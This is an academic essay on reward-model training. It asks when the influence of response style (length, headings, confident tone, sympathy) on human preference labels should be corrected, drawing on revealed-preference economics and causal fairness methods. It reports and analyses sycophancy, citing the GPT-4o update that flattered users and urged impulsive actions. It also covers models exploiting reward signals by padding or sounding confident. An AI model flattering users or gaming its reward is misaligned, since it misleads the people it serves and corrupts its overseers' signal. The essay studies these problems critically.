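The strongest objection to calling a real influence "spurious" is that the word suggests the wrong remedy. People who hear that a correlation is spurious tend to look for a problem with the sample. In the co-occurrence case, they would be right. A developer could collect more complete short responses and more incomplete long ones until length and completeness were unrelated, and the 30-point gap in approval would disappear. In the influence case, where length itself sways raters, the same work would leave the gap at 30 points and only measure it more precisely. The developer would have to change the conditions under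 which raters judge, correct the labels using other evidence, or choose a different target.

Wang and colleagues partly recognise this when they argue that a larger dataset won't remove such biases. That is right for the influence case but too pessimistic for the co-occurrence case, where more data can help as long as some long responses are incomplete or some short ones are complete.

Wang and colleagues also mix the two cases in their work on sycophancy. They worry that annotators may favour responses that flatter them, which would be an influence. To study this, they took 1,727 examples and added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen response with 80% probability, and otherwise to the rejected one. The phrase could not have influenced the choice, because the researchers added it after the choice was made. Their dataset therefore contains a co-occurrence, and removing it would not show that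 the method can correct labels from people who like flattery.

The word can also settle a question of value before anyone has discussed it. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, write in their introduction that raters disproportionately favour longer outputs, and they call the resulting correlation spurious. They trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from the length of a response, and then trained the reward model to make its scores as uncorrelated as possible with those predictions. These were the results on held-out human labels with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model:

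| Reward model | All pairs | People chose the longer response | People chose the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| After removing the link with length | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% to the model no longer using a shortcut, not to a loss of ability. A model that ranked responses by length alone would score 100% on those pairs without understanding anything, so some of the ordinary model's accuracy there isn't evidence of judgement. But some of the lost accuracy may have reflected good judgement, because people may have chosen some of the longer responses for reasons the reward model ought to learn.

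Zhao and colleagues raise this doubt themselves in their discussion of limitations, where they leave open "whether human preferences are entirely independent of length". People often prefer detailed responses, which tend to be longer, and users sometimes ask for a long answer. The preference for detail could be a co-occurrence, in which readers value what the extra words say and length has no effect of its own. Even then, a correct reward would correlate positively with length, so forcing that correlation to zero would be a mistake. A request for a long answer is different because it makes length part of the task. A 100-word response to a request for 1,000 words fails by any of the three targets.

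The measurement argument justifies calling an influence spurious when the target is quality and someone has an independent way to check it. If either condition is missing, "unwanted influence" is a better description, because it doesn't imply that the sample is at fault and it prompts readers to ask who doesn't want the influence. Researchers who use that term should still name the target. "Padding makes raters choose a response more often but does not make it more correct" is clearer than "length is a spurious feature" because it states two claims that an experiment could test.

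## Judging by what the rater would choose on reflection

The rater is the most obvious person to object to an influence on their choice. A rater who chose an answer partly for its headings may be quite content with that, but one who chose an answer because its confident tone hid a mistake would probably take the choice back after learning of the mistake. Most standards based on the rater's own judgement use this difference, but the simplest one does not.

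### Taking the choice at face value

Under the standard of deference, the rater prefers whatever they chose, and the reward model should learn that preference. Economists call this idea revealed preference. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe two reasons for accepting it. One is that choices reveal people's real aims, and the other is that choices deserve respect simply "because they are choices", even if no clear aim lies behind them.

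Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, write the issue as an equation:

error = D(X) − D*(X)

D(X) is the decision a person makes in circumstances X. D*(X) is the decision they would make if they understood the situation, had all the information they could feasibly get, and thought it through. The error is the difference between the two. Deference assumes that the error is zero, or too small to justify interfering. Recommender systems assume that errors average out among similar people, and nudges assume that most people err in the same direction. Similarly, an ordinary reward model in effect treats errors as noise, while a fixed penalty on length assumes that length misleads everyone in the same way.

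The case for deferring to raters is strongest for headings. If readers like headings, a developer who trains a reward model to ignore them is replacing many people's taste with their own. Doing this for the readers' own good is paternalistic, and the developer may not know what is good for them. Layout that looks decorative can be useful. Ludwig and colleagues describe a study of court summonses in New York City, where 47% of recipients had failed to appear. When researchers simplified the form and put the time and place of the hearing near the top, failures to appear fell by 7 percentage points.

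The charge of paternalism is weaker when the rater chooses on someone else's behalf. A visitor to Chatbot Arena picks an answer to their own question, but a paid annotator picks one for strangers. Discounting the annotator's liking for headings doesn't wrong the annotator, because that liking matters only as evidence of what users would like. A developer who wants to defer to anyone should defer to users.

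### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like a response. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

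For example, suppose a flattering response scores 0.4 lower than a plain one on the main signal and 0.6 higher on the thumbs signal. If the main signal gets 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal gets 20%, the flattering response scores 0.20 lower overall. If the weights are equal, it scores 0.10 higher, and training will make flattery more common.

In an OpenAI A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Automated evaluations also generally looked good, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

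Someone who favours deference can reply that OpenAI looked at the wrong choices. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one response, and a short test can't show how people feel after weeks of flattery. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would still mean deferring to users, but to a judgement they make later.

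However, this reply explains only part of the decision. OpenAI also pointed out that its Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. That objection would apply even if users never tired of flattery.

The episode doesn't show how much harm the thumbs signal did, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have caused the problem together. The problem also went beyond style, since a model that urges someone to act on impulse is giving bad advice. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a collection of reactions, quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who considers any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something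 went wrong.

### What the rater would choose with the facts

Under a more demanding standard, an influence is unwanted if the rater would disown it after checking the facts. This standard draws on philosophers who define a person's good by what that person would want if they knew enough. Murphy (1999) quotes Richard Brandt's version, in which a desire is rational if the person would still have it after "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for confronting desires with relevant information. Loeb (1995) quotes Peter Railton's version, in which a person's good is what they would want themselves to want if they considered their present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning.

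In the example of the false claim that wine improves sleep, a confident tone made no difference to raters who noticed the error. Under the informed-preference standard, we should measure the effect of tone among raters who know about the error, because that is the effect they would endorse. In causal terms, this means holding the mediator, whether the rater notices the error, fixed at "noticed."

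Headings can pass the same test. A researcher could tell raters that two versions of an answer give the same advice and ask whether they still prefer the one with headings. Many probably would, because the headings save them time.

An informed rater's choice depends on whom they are choosing for. A rater who learned everything about sleep would no longer need an explanation of why morning light helps, and might prefer a one-line answer. Railton's version avoids this result because the informed rater considers what would be good for their actual, less informed self, who still needs the explanation.

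Information won't remove every objectionable preference. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (2010) observes that some preferences are so perverse that they lose any claim to respect, and contrasts feeding a starving person with indulging the same person's sadism. A rater who enjoys an answer that mocks someone else might enjoy it just as much after checking every fact. To discount that preference, a developer would need a reason other than the rater's ignorance.

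The main practical difficulty is that nobody observes the fully informed choice. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts and notes that they could give us a standard for our good even if we cannot use it when we choose. Researchers can tell raters about an error only if someone has already found it. They also have to decide which facts are relevant. For example, a rater might react differently after learning that headings sway most people, although this is not a fact about the answers. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* grants that such theories face significant conceptual and practical challenges, but concludes that welfare economists can justifiably rely on them.

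Ludwig and colleagues suggest an admittedly imperfect test. Researchers could give a small random sample of people new information and new ways of framing a decision, then see who changes their mind. People who have already reached a considered judgement should be less likely to change theirs. But a rater with a firm false belief about wine would pass this test. A rater who values headings would also fail it if the researcher moved the headings to the other answer.

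What a person prefers on reflection can also depend on when they reflect. Suppose someone who can't sleep at 3 a.m. prefers an answer that opens with sympathy, but the next morning prefers one that gets straight to the advice. The morning choice might be more considered, or the person may have forgotten how much the sympathy helped. Bernheim and Rangel discuss a similar conflict between choices made in advance and choices made in the moment, and argue that the choices alone can't settle which should count. If we ask the person in the morning which choice to respect, we get another morning choice, and we could then ask whether to respect that one, and so on. OpenAI took a side in a conflict of this kind when it decided to favour long-term satisfaction over immediate reactions.

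### Choices that change with the frame

Economists have also tried to draw conclusions from people's choices without guessing what an idealised version of them would want. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, describe a choice by two things, the set of alternatives A and a frame f. A frame is observable information that affects the choice although it is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives, such as the order of candidates on a ballot. The function c(A, f) gives the alternative that a person picks from A in frame f. Salant and Rubinstein rank x above y only if the person picks x from the pair in every frame:

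c({x, y}, f) = x for every f

Suppose x and y are two answers about sleep. One recommends morning light, and the other recommends avoiding caffeine. Both are correct, and our rater finds them hard to compare. A researcher shows the pair twice and swaps the formatting:

| Frame | Answer with headings | Plain answer | Rater's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | x | y | x |
| f2 | y | x | y |

The rater picks x in f1 and y in f2, so the rule ranks neither above the other. If the rater picks x over a third answer, z, however the researcher formats them, the rule ranks x above z.

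Bernheim and Rangel developed a similar rule independently. They pair each set of options X with an ancillary condition d, a feature of the situation that may affect behaviour but that the person evaluating the outcome treats as irrelevant. C(X, d) contains the options that the person is willing to choose. G is the collection of choice situations that we accept as evidence about the person's welfare. They write x P* y when x is unambiguously chosen over y:

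x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any (X, d) in G where X contains both x and y

For preference labels, where X contains only two responses, this agrees with Salant and Rubinstein's rule if the rater always picks exactly one. With larger sets it is stricter, because the rater must never choose y from a set that also contains x.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* never produces a cycle, such as x above y, y above z and z above x. They also show that if someone picks an option from a set under any condition in G, P* never ranks another option in that set above it. Among all rules with this property, P* ranks the most pairs. It therefore keeps much of the appeal of deferring to people's choices, but it leaves conflicting choices unresolved.

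Having no ranking is different from a tie. Suppose the researcher adds a useful sentence to x to make x+. Because x+ and x are otherwise the same, the rater notices the extra sentence and picks x+ whichever version has headings. But x+ and y are still hard to compare, so the rater again picks whichever has headings. The rule ranks x+ above x but ranks neither of them against y. A reward model can't represent this pattern because it assigns each answer a number, so if x and y had equal scores, x+ would have to score higher than y.

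The difference matters for style control. Suppose 50 of 100 raters choose x in both frames, 20 choose y in both, and 30 follow the headings. Then x wins 80% of comparisons when it has headings and 50% when y has them. A Bradley-Terry model with a term for headings averages the two log odds:

[log(80/20) + log(50/50)] / 2 = 0.69

The model therefore predicts that x would win 67% of comparisons if both responses had the same formatting. This is a reasonable summary of the group, but it assigns a preference between x and y to 30 people whose choices don't reveal one. If each rater sees the pair only once, the researcher can't tell who these people are.

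### When a choice is a mistake

To reduce the ambiguity, Bernheim and Rangel allow us to remove a choice situation from G if there is good evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road. These visitors have not chosen to risk being hit by traffic from the right, so we should look instead at what they do when they notice that traffic.

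The same reasoning applies to the wine example. If a rater prefers a sound answer to one that recommends wine cautiously, but prefers the wine answer when it sounds confident, the two choices conflict and the rule at first ranks neither answer higher. But if the rater can't say afterwards whether the confident answer recommended alcohol, there is a good case for excluding that choice. The rule then ranks the sound answer higher, based on the remaining choice.

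Under this definition, a choice counts as a mistake only if there is evidence that the rater misunderstood the options and other choices by the same person contradict it. Poor taste or a researcher's dislike of the choice is not enough. Bernheim and Rangel accept evidence from a simple test of knowledge or from the person's own statement that they overlooked something. They also suggest provisionally treating doubtful situations as suspect, so that anyone who disagrees can include them again and see how much the ranking changes.

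### Is style part of the answer?

The example with headings depends on treating formatting as a frame. If formatting is instead part of the answer, the rater chose among four options, x and y each with and without headings. They preferred x with headings to plain y, and y with headings to plain x. These choices don't conflict, because someone who cares more about headings than about the difference between light and caffeine would make both. In that case, a developer should add headings to either answer. To learn whether raters prefer x or y, the developer would have to show both answers in the same format.

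Bernheim and Rangel offer a test for separating features of an option from features of the situation in which a person chooses it. The test is whether the feature would stay the same if someone else chose on the person's behalf. If a planner picks a red or green car for someone, its colour is the same as if that person had picked it, so colour is a feature of the car. The time at which the person would have chosen is a feature of the situation, because it no longer applies once the planner chooses. Bernheim and Rangel add that analysts may separate the two differently and still use their rule.

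By this test, most style is part of the answer. A user of a language model trained on preference labels sees a response's headings, length and tone, but not whether it was on the left or right of an annotator's screen. *Contracts with Framing* (Salant and Siegel, 2018) studies frames that buyers encounter only at the point of sale, so their effect is probably temporary, whereas a user who returns to a sleep plan a week later will still see its headings.

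The annotation process can still turn formatting into a frame. If the annotation platform displays headings but the user's application shows raw symbols, users never see the layout that raters liked. Headings may also help annotators compare two long answers side by side, which ordinary users don't have to do. The effect of headings would then come partly from the comparison and partly from their value to a reader.

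Style is therefore a frame only if it is not part of what the reader receives and values. We can check what readers receive by looking at the finished product, but it is harder to establish what they value, because a person who likes headings and a person who absent-mindedly follows them may make the same choices. Salant and Rubinstein warn against applying their model when the supposed frame is relevant to a rational assessment, but we can't tell from the choices whether headings are relevant in this way. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* goes further and argues, against both frameworks, that frames themselves matter for welfare.

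### Working back from behaviour

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) treat this as a general difficulty with algorithms that learn from people. An inversion problem is one where the goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, that we have to infer from behaviour. Their example is an imagined smart pantry that learns what its owner eats. The owner can't resist crisps and used to manage this by buying only small bags. Because the crisps always disappear, the pantry correctly predicts that the owner will eat them and orders more, in bigger bags, which serves the owner badly.

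Chatbot users who enjoy flattery resemble the owner of the pantry. A paid annotator is more like a radiologist, another example from Kleinberg and colleagues. An algorithm trained on radiologists' reports is meant to capture their expert judgement, but it also learns the errors they make when tired. Some studies suggest that errors are up to 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start, yet Kleinberg and colleagues know of no such algorithm that corrects for this. *Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) likewise argues that algorithms trained on behaviour fail to reflect preferences when psychological biases affect people's decisions.

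More labels of the same kind won't solve an inversion problem, because they only make predictions of behaviour more accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues recommend comparing quick, automatic responses with more deliberate ones, and surveying a small sample about what people actually want. They cite an audit of Facebook in which the news feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than users' interest in them would justify. When asked directly, users valued posts by friends of either race about equally. A similar study of preference labels could give a small group of raters much more time and help with checking, and use the results to correct the larger dataset.

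Even then, the researchers might have to extrapolate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding headings raises a response's chance of being chosen by 24 points when raters have one minute, 16 points when they have three, and 12 points when they have nine. Let n be the number of times the researchers have tripled the time. Both of these curves fit the results exactly:

gap = 8 + 16 × (1/2)^n

gap = 48 / (n + 2)

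On the first curve, the effect of headings levels off at 8 points, which might be how much raters really value them. On the second, it eventually falls to zero. The data don't show which curve is right, so Kleinberg and colleagues argue that researchers need an explicit psychological model to draw conclusions beyond what they have measured. They also say most of the necessary methods don't exist yet, although an imperfect correction can still be useful.

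In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to a broader practice in behavioural economics. Economists often treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. Infante and colleagues argue that this assumes an inner rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, a picture they consider psychologically and philosophically problematic.

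Their objection is strongest for the rater who follows the headings when comparing two good answers. That rater may have no hidden preference between light and caffeine to recover. If a researcher presses the rater to think harder, the rater may form a preference on the spot, and different questions could lead to a different one. Kleinberg and colleagues partly concede this in a footnote, where they say that nobody can hope to measure true preferences and that they mean what people would choose after more deliberation.

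The objection is weaker when a rater only lacks a fact. If we tell the rater that wine disrupts sleep and they change their choice, we have observed a second real choice and don't need to imagine an inner agent who made it. Bernheim and Rangel also avoid much of the difficulty, because they leave pairs unranked when choices conflict and don't try to recover a hidden preference.

### The four edits

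These standards lead to different verdicts on the four edits to the answer about sleep. The table shows, for each standard, whether a reward model should keep the credit that raters gave each edit. The verdicts for informed preference are the same as those for the deliberate choices that Kleinberg and colleagues want to recover.

| Edit | Deference | Informed preference | Unambiguous choice |
|---|---|---|---|
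| Add useful advice | Keep | Keep if raters still want it after checking it | Keep if raters choose it in every frame |
| Add headings | Keep | Keep if raters still want them when they know the advice is the same | Keep if headings are part of the answer |
| State the false claim more confidently | Keep | Remove | Remove after excluding raters who missed the error |
| Open with a sympathetic line | Keep | Depends on when and how raters reflect | Keep if the line is part of the answer and raters choose it consistently |

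The false claim is the clearest case against deference. The verdict on the sympathetic line depends largely on whose reflection counts. Some users will always want the line and others never will, so no single verdict can satisfy everyone. After the rollback, OpenAI similarly said that one default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users, and it planned to let people choose among several. Personal settings would let a developer respect both groups, but they wouldn't help a user who wants sympathy at night and brevity in the morning.

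Removing the credit for a confident tone only makes the reward model indifferent to it, but Railton's version of the standard favors caution. If the informed rater had to choose which version of the answer their earlier, uninformed self would read, they should pick the cautious one, because its readers are more likely to notice the error.

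## Judging by rules set from outside the rater

A recruiter who rejects women can't defend the practice by showing that he would still prefer men after careful reflection, because the rule against it doesn't depend on his agreement. A developer could likewise decide what a reward model should ignore without asking what raters would endorse. Developers can write such rules precisely by listing the causal paths through which an attribute is allowed to affect a decision, a method from research on algorithmic discrimination.

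### Permitted pathways in university admissions

The usual example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. According to *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), the university admitted 44.3% of the men who applied and 34.6% of the women. Women had applied to more competitive departments. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues note in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) that women had a slightly higher acceptance rate than men after adjusting for department.

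An invented version with two departments, and some bias against women in both, shows how to separate the routes:

| Department | Men who apply here | Women who apply here | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less competitive | 70% | 30% | 60% | 55% |
| More competitive | 30% | 70% | 20% | 15% |

Overall, the university admits 48% of men and 27% of women, a gap of 21 points. The causal graph has arrows from gender to department, from department to the admission decision, and from gender directly to the decision.

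To measure the direct route, suppose each woman applies to the same department as before but the committee treats her application as it would a man's:

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20% = 32%

The direct route therefore accounts for 32 − 27 = 5 points, and the route through department accounts for the other 48 − 32 = 16.

Kilbertus and colleagues call department a resolving variable if gender influences it "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". Any effect of gender that reaches the decision without passing through a resolving variable is unresolved discrimination. Given the same admissions records, the university has to remove 5 points of the gap if we accept department as a resolving variable, and all 21 if we accept no resolving variables.

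Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, turn this kind of rule into a constraint on a statistical model. They set lower and upper limits on the effect along the forbidden routes, then find the model that fits the data best within those limits. They tried this on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would reoffend. For illustration, they let race affect the prediction through prior convictions but not directly. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from Caucasian to African-American along the direct route multiplied the predicted odds of reoffending by 1.3. They required this odds ratio to stay between 0.95 and 1.05.

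| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 67.8% |
| Direct effect of race limited | 66.4% |
| Race removed from the outcome model | 64.0% |

On the single dataset tested, limiting one route reduced accuracy less than removing race from the model did. Nabi and Shpitser don't consider the remaining loss a defect, because they think a fair model can't use some of the information that would improve its predictions.

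Their method also discards some information it could have kept, because it predicts by averaging over the variables that the forbidden routes pass through and ignores the person's own values. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, correct those values instead. Suppose a biased examiner takes 5 marks off every woman's test. Two women with 65 and 75 marks would be corrected to 70 and 80, which keeps the difference between them. Averaging over marks would lose it.

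### Choosing which routes to permit

None of these methods can establish whether a university should accept department as a resolving variable. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) accepts the route through department if applicants control their choice of department. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) counts the same route as unfair if women avoid some departments because of cultural pressure. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes a similar distinction for race. An admissions committee might accept an effect of race that passes through college preparation but reject one that passes through test scores, if the scores reflect access to coaching or cultural bias in the test.

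Whether an influence is acceptable can also depend on the job. Nabi and Shpitser observe that a fitness test may be appropriate for construction workers but not for accountants. If gender affects hiring through the test, that effect is then acceptable when hiring construction workers but discriminatory when hiring accountants.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, build this outside judgement into their procedure. They draw on the American legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms a protected group. An employer can defend the practice as a business necessity, for instance because it measures something the job requires. The inputs to their procedure are therefore the data, a simplified causal graph, and a list of the variables that count as business necessities.

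Plečko and Bareinboim, for example, analyse a gap of $14,000 a year between the average pay of men and women in United States census data. They estimate that about $9,980 comes directly from gender and about $5,126 passes through marital status, education and work, while a smaller effect through age, race and nationality reduces the gap. The $5,126 is evidence of discrimination only if marital status, education and work are not on the list of variables allowed to affect pay. More generally, they argue that fair prediction needs a new definition of "ground truth", because the records contain the bias that the model is supposed to avoid.

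### Style in place of gender

Researchers have begun to apply fairness methods to language models, but mostly to protect groups of people. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) trains reward models with a sensitive attribute, which should not influence decisions, and an unrestricted attribute, which may influence them in context. Its sensitive attributes are demographic. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) varies only the demographic information in a prompt.

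The closest precedent for style is the length correction by Dubois and colleagues, but it removes the entire effect of length on an AI judge, including any effect of the information in the extra words. Hu and colleagues compare responses of similar length, which has the same drawback. No published work appears to have sorted the routes from style to preference label into permitted and forbidden ones, so the following is an analogy.

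Style corresponds to gender, and the preference label to the admission decision. Information the rater gains from the response is a permitted mediator, like department, while a false impression of expertise is a forbidden one. In the earlier invented example, 100 extra words raised the reward by 0.50, of which 0.25 came from useful information, 0.10 from easier reading and 0.15 from a false impression of expertise.

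Easier reading is on neither list, so the result depends on which of the two defaults described by Kilbertus and colleagues applies. On the sceptic's view, every route is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable. On the benevolent view, every route is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, a variable that should not affect the prediction. If information is the only resolving variable, the sceptic's view keeps 0.25. If the false impression is the only proxy, the benevolent view keeps 0.35. A developer who wrote down only the two obvious cases would still have to choose a default, and that choice would decide how headings and warm openings are treated.

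The sceptic's rule does settle which credit to keep when an impression is partly deserved. If extra words make the writer seem expert by conveying useful information, the route passes through a resolving variable and the credit stays. The rule removes any credit the writer gets for seeming expert just because the response is longer, since that route bypasses the information. The benevolent rule gives the same result only if the proxy is a *false* impression of expertise. Forbidding any impression of expertise would also remove the deserved credit.

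Permitting a route doesn't determine how strongly it may affect the trained model. *Mind the Gap* (2024) distinguishes a prediction score from the decision based on it. A bank that lends to everyone whose chance of repaying is above 50% will accept everyone with a 51% chance and reject everyone with a 49% chance, so a small difference in scores becomes the difference between getting a loan and being refused. Under what the paper calls weak business necessity, a permitted attribute may affect the score as much as it affects the real outcome, but turning scores into decisions must not enlarge that effect. Under strong business necessity, it may.

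The same question applies to reward models. In the sleep example, 60% of raters preferred the long answer, but a language model trained hard enough for high scores wrote it 98% of the time. Suppose that preference came entirely from useful information. On the weak version, the developer could keep the reward gap of 0.4 but would have to prevent training from making the model write the long answer almost every time. On the strong version, the 98% rate would be acceptable.

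### Where the analogy strains

Berkeley recorded each applicant's department, but preference datasets don't record what a rater learned or how expert the writer seemed. We could ask raters, but a rater who felt impressed might report having learned something even if they hadn't.

Even with those measurements, some effects would remain unknown. Raters who know a subject well may notice more errors and also be harder to please. Comparing raters who noticed an error with raters who missed it would then mix the effect of noticing with the effect of being strict. Assigning the tone of each response at random doesn't solve this, because it doesn't randomise who notices the error. Chiappa and Gillam point out that when there is an unobserved confounder between a mediator and the outcome, such effects can't be computed from the data with simple methods such as regression.

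Nabi and Shpitser recommend measuring the confounder if possible, and otherwise limiting the combined effect of a larger set of routes that includes the forbidden one. For example, researchers might find that information accounts for 0.25 of the 0.50, but be unable to divide the remaining 0.25 between easier reading and the false impression. If both routes raise the reward, the false impression can't add more than 0.25. But if the extra words make the response harder to read and so lower its reward by 0.10, the false impression must add 0.35, which exceeds the limit. Even when the limit holds, removing the whole 0.25 also removes any deserved increase from easier reading.

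Nabi and Shpitser reject deleting arrows from the causal graph until the effect becomes computable, which they call "redefining success". Doing so is very tempting with style, because we could avoid the problem by assuming that length affects raters only through a false impression.

Better statistics on existing labels won't remove the difficulty either. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that in general no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the variables can determine whether a predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Their proof uses two graphs that produce identical data, one with unresolved discrimination and one without. The data match only because effects happen to balance exactly, and assuming that such coincidences don't occur can sometimes settle the question. But Kilbertus and colleagues argue that predictors produce such balances naturally. Even in the original example,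 no previous work had definitively settled whether the Berkeley admissions were fair once unobserved confounding is allowed for, according to *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025).

The analogy with gender is also strained because style does not come before content the way gender comes before the choice of department. A writer with more to say writes more, so information also affects length. Nabi and Shpitser explain separate causal routes by imagining a treatment that splits into parts. Smoking delivers both smoke and nicotine, while a nicotine patch delivers only nicotine. Padding resembles the patch because it adds length without information. But nobody can add a recipe's missing steps without adding words, so adding information without length is often impossible.

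The reason for the rule is also different. A university wrongs a woman if it rejects her because of her gender, but a reward model can't wrong a response by undervaluing it, so any objection to a route has to come from the route's effects on users or from what the reward model is supposed to predict. Information is an attractive permitted mediator because most users want it. People may still disagree about what counts as information, as a beginner and a musician would about the explanation of ABC notation.

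### Whether a route makes judgements more accurate

A simpler, truth-tracking standard would permit a route if it makes raters' judgements more accurate and block it if it makes them less accurate. This standard needs no list of mediators, and researchers can check the result for factual answers. It would permit the influence of useful advice if the advice leads raters to recognise the more complete answer, and block the influence of a confident tone that hides an error.

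Headings could also pass if they help a rater find the sentence that needs checking. The format experiment by Malaviya and colleagues can't show whether headings do this, because the test needs some wrong answers and all the answers in the experiment were correct.

Truth-tracking is harder to apply when a cue is informative now but may not stay so. The invented raters who judge only by length approve 64% of complete responses and 46% of incomplete ones, so they recognise complete responses better than chance without looking for completeness. Their habit passes a simple test of accuracy. Once a language model pads every response, they approve 70% of both kinds, and length no longer helps them tell the two apart. A developer should therefore test accuracy on the responses that training is likely to produce as well as on those in the dataset.

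Expressed confidence works in a similar way. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones sound confident. A confident answer is then right 67% of the time, so it makes sense for a rater to trust confident answers more. If training then makes every answer sound confident, a confident answer is right only 50% of the time, and a rater who still trusts confidence no longer benefits from doing so.

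The meaning of "accurate" also matters. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and raters accept 70% of its answers when the tone is cautious and 90% when it is confident, whether the answers are right or wrong.

| Tone | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct judgements in total | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 63% | 3% | 66% | 7% |
| Confident | 81% | 1% | 82% | 9% |

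All figures are shares of all answers. The confident tone has made raters more accurate overall because it leads them to trust the model, whose answers are usually right. But it has not helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, and they now accept more wrong answers. The better the model, the more easily raters can score well on overall accuracy by trusting every answer. A reward model needs labels that distinguish good responses from bad ones, so the relevant test is whether the route from style to label helps raters make that distinction, which the confident tone does not.

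Truth-tracking is little use where there is no fact to get right. A sympathetic opening about a bad night doesn't change how well the rater judges the advice, unless it also makes them less critical. Blocking every route from style to rating that doesn't improve accuracy would remove all credit for warmth, humour and elegance, even in poems and messages of condolence. It seems more reasonable to use truth-tracking to reject routes that mislead, and to judge harmless pleasures by another standard.

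### Written standards

Developers can also write down what makes a response good. Under the *HelpSteer3-Preference* guidelines, for example, headings may break a tie between two correct responses, but they should never cause a wrong answer to be rated above a right one.

A reward model with a fixed bonus for headings can't always follow that rule. If headings add 0.3 to the score, they will outweigh any difference in correctness smaller than 0.3. A written standard can therefore permit an influence in some comparisons and forbid it in others, even though the rater responds to headings the same way each time.

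OpenAI's Model Spec discourages sycophancy, and its first version, from May 2024, also advised against redundant text, because it wastes users' time and because businesses that build on OpenAI's models generally pay by the token. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company's Claude models should behave. It likewise rejects flattery, and says Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is.

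These documents support some verdicts more clearly than others. A paragraph that repeats the rest of the response is redundant under almost any reading. A sympathetic line about a bad night expresses concern without praising the user or endorsing a false belief, so someone still has to decide whether it is ordinary kindness or the start of flattery.

Raters may also fail to follow written rules, as they did in the attention checks by Hosking and colleagues. A developer has a documented reason to correct a label that breaks the instructions, but correcting a label on a point the instructions don't cover means writing a new rule.

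### Who sets the rules, and for whom

All of these standards move authority away from the rater. Under permitted pathways, it goes to whoever lists the mediators. Under truth-tracking, it goes to whoever decides which answers are right, which is uncontroversial for arithmetic but much less so for politics. Under written standards, it goes mostly to the developer, who may then decide how millions of people receive advice.

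A developer can reply that leaving every route open is not neutral, because it gives authority to the annotators who happened to supply the labels, and training can turn a narrow majority among them into near-uniform behaviour. Critics can at least read a published rule and object to it. But this reply is limited, because courts can overrule an employer's account of business necessity, whereas users who dislike a developer's rule may have no remedy except to leave. Plečko and Bareinboim want engineers to measure the effects, and social scientists, lawyers and policymakers to help interpret them. A similar division of work would let people outside the company help decide which effects of style are acceptable.

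A single rule may also serve some users badly. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests have no well-defined expected length. It reports that even on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, one model's score ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to aim for. The paper proposes stating the desired length in the instruction, which makes following it part of the task. This helps users who know what length they want, but someone asking about insomnia may not know how much there is to say.

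The fitness test suggests another answer: let the permitted routes vary with context. Warmth could count in a conversation about grief but not in one about fixing a program. Varying the rules for hidden errors is harder to justify, because hardly any user benefits from missing a mistake. A single rule is therefore easier to defend where style misleads people than where their tastes in style differ.

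Developers also have interests, which they could present as standards of quality. American employment law has a long-running debate about a similar problem. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes one view on which any policy that raises profits can count as a business necessity, because it helps keep the firm from failing. The opposing view is that a competitive firm could often survive without such a policy, so it isn't necessary.

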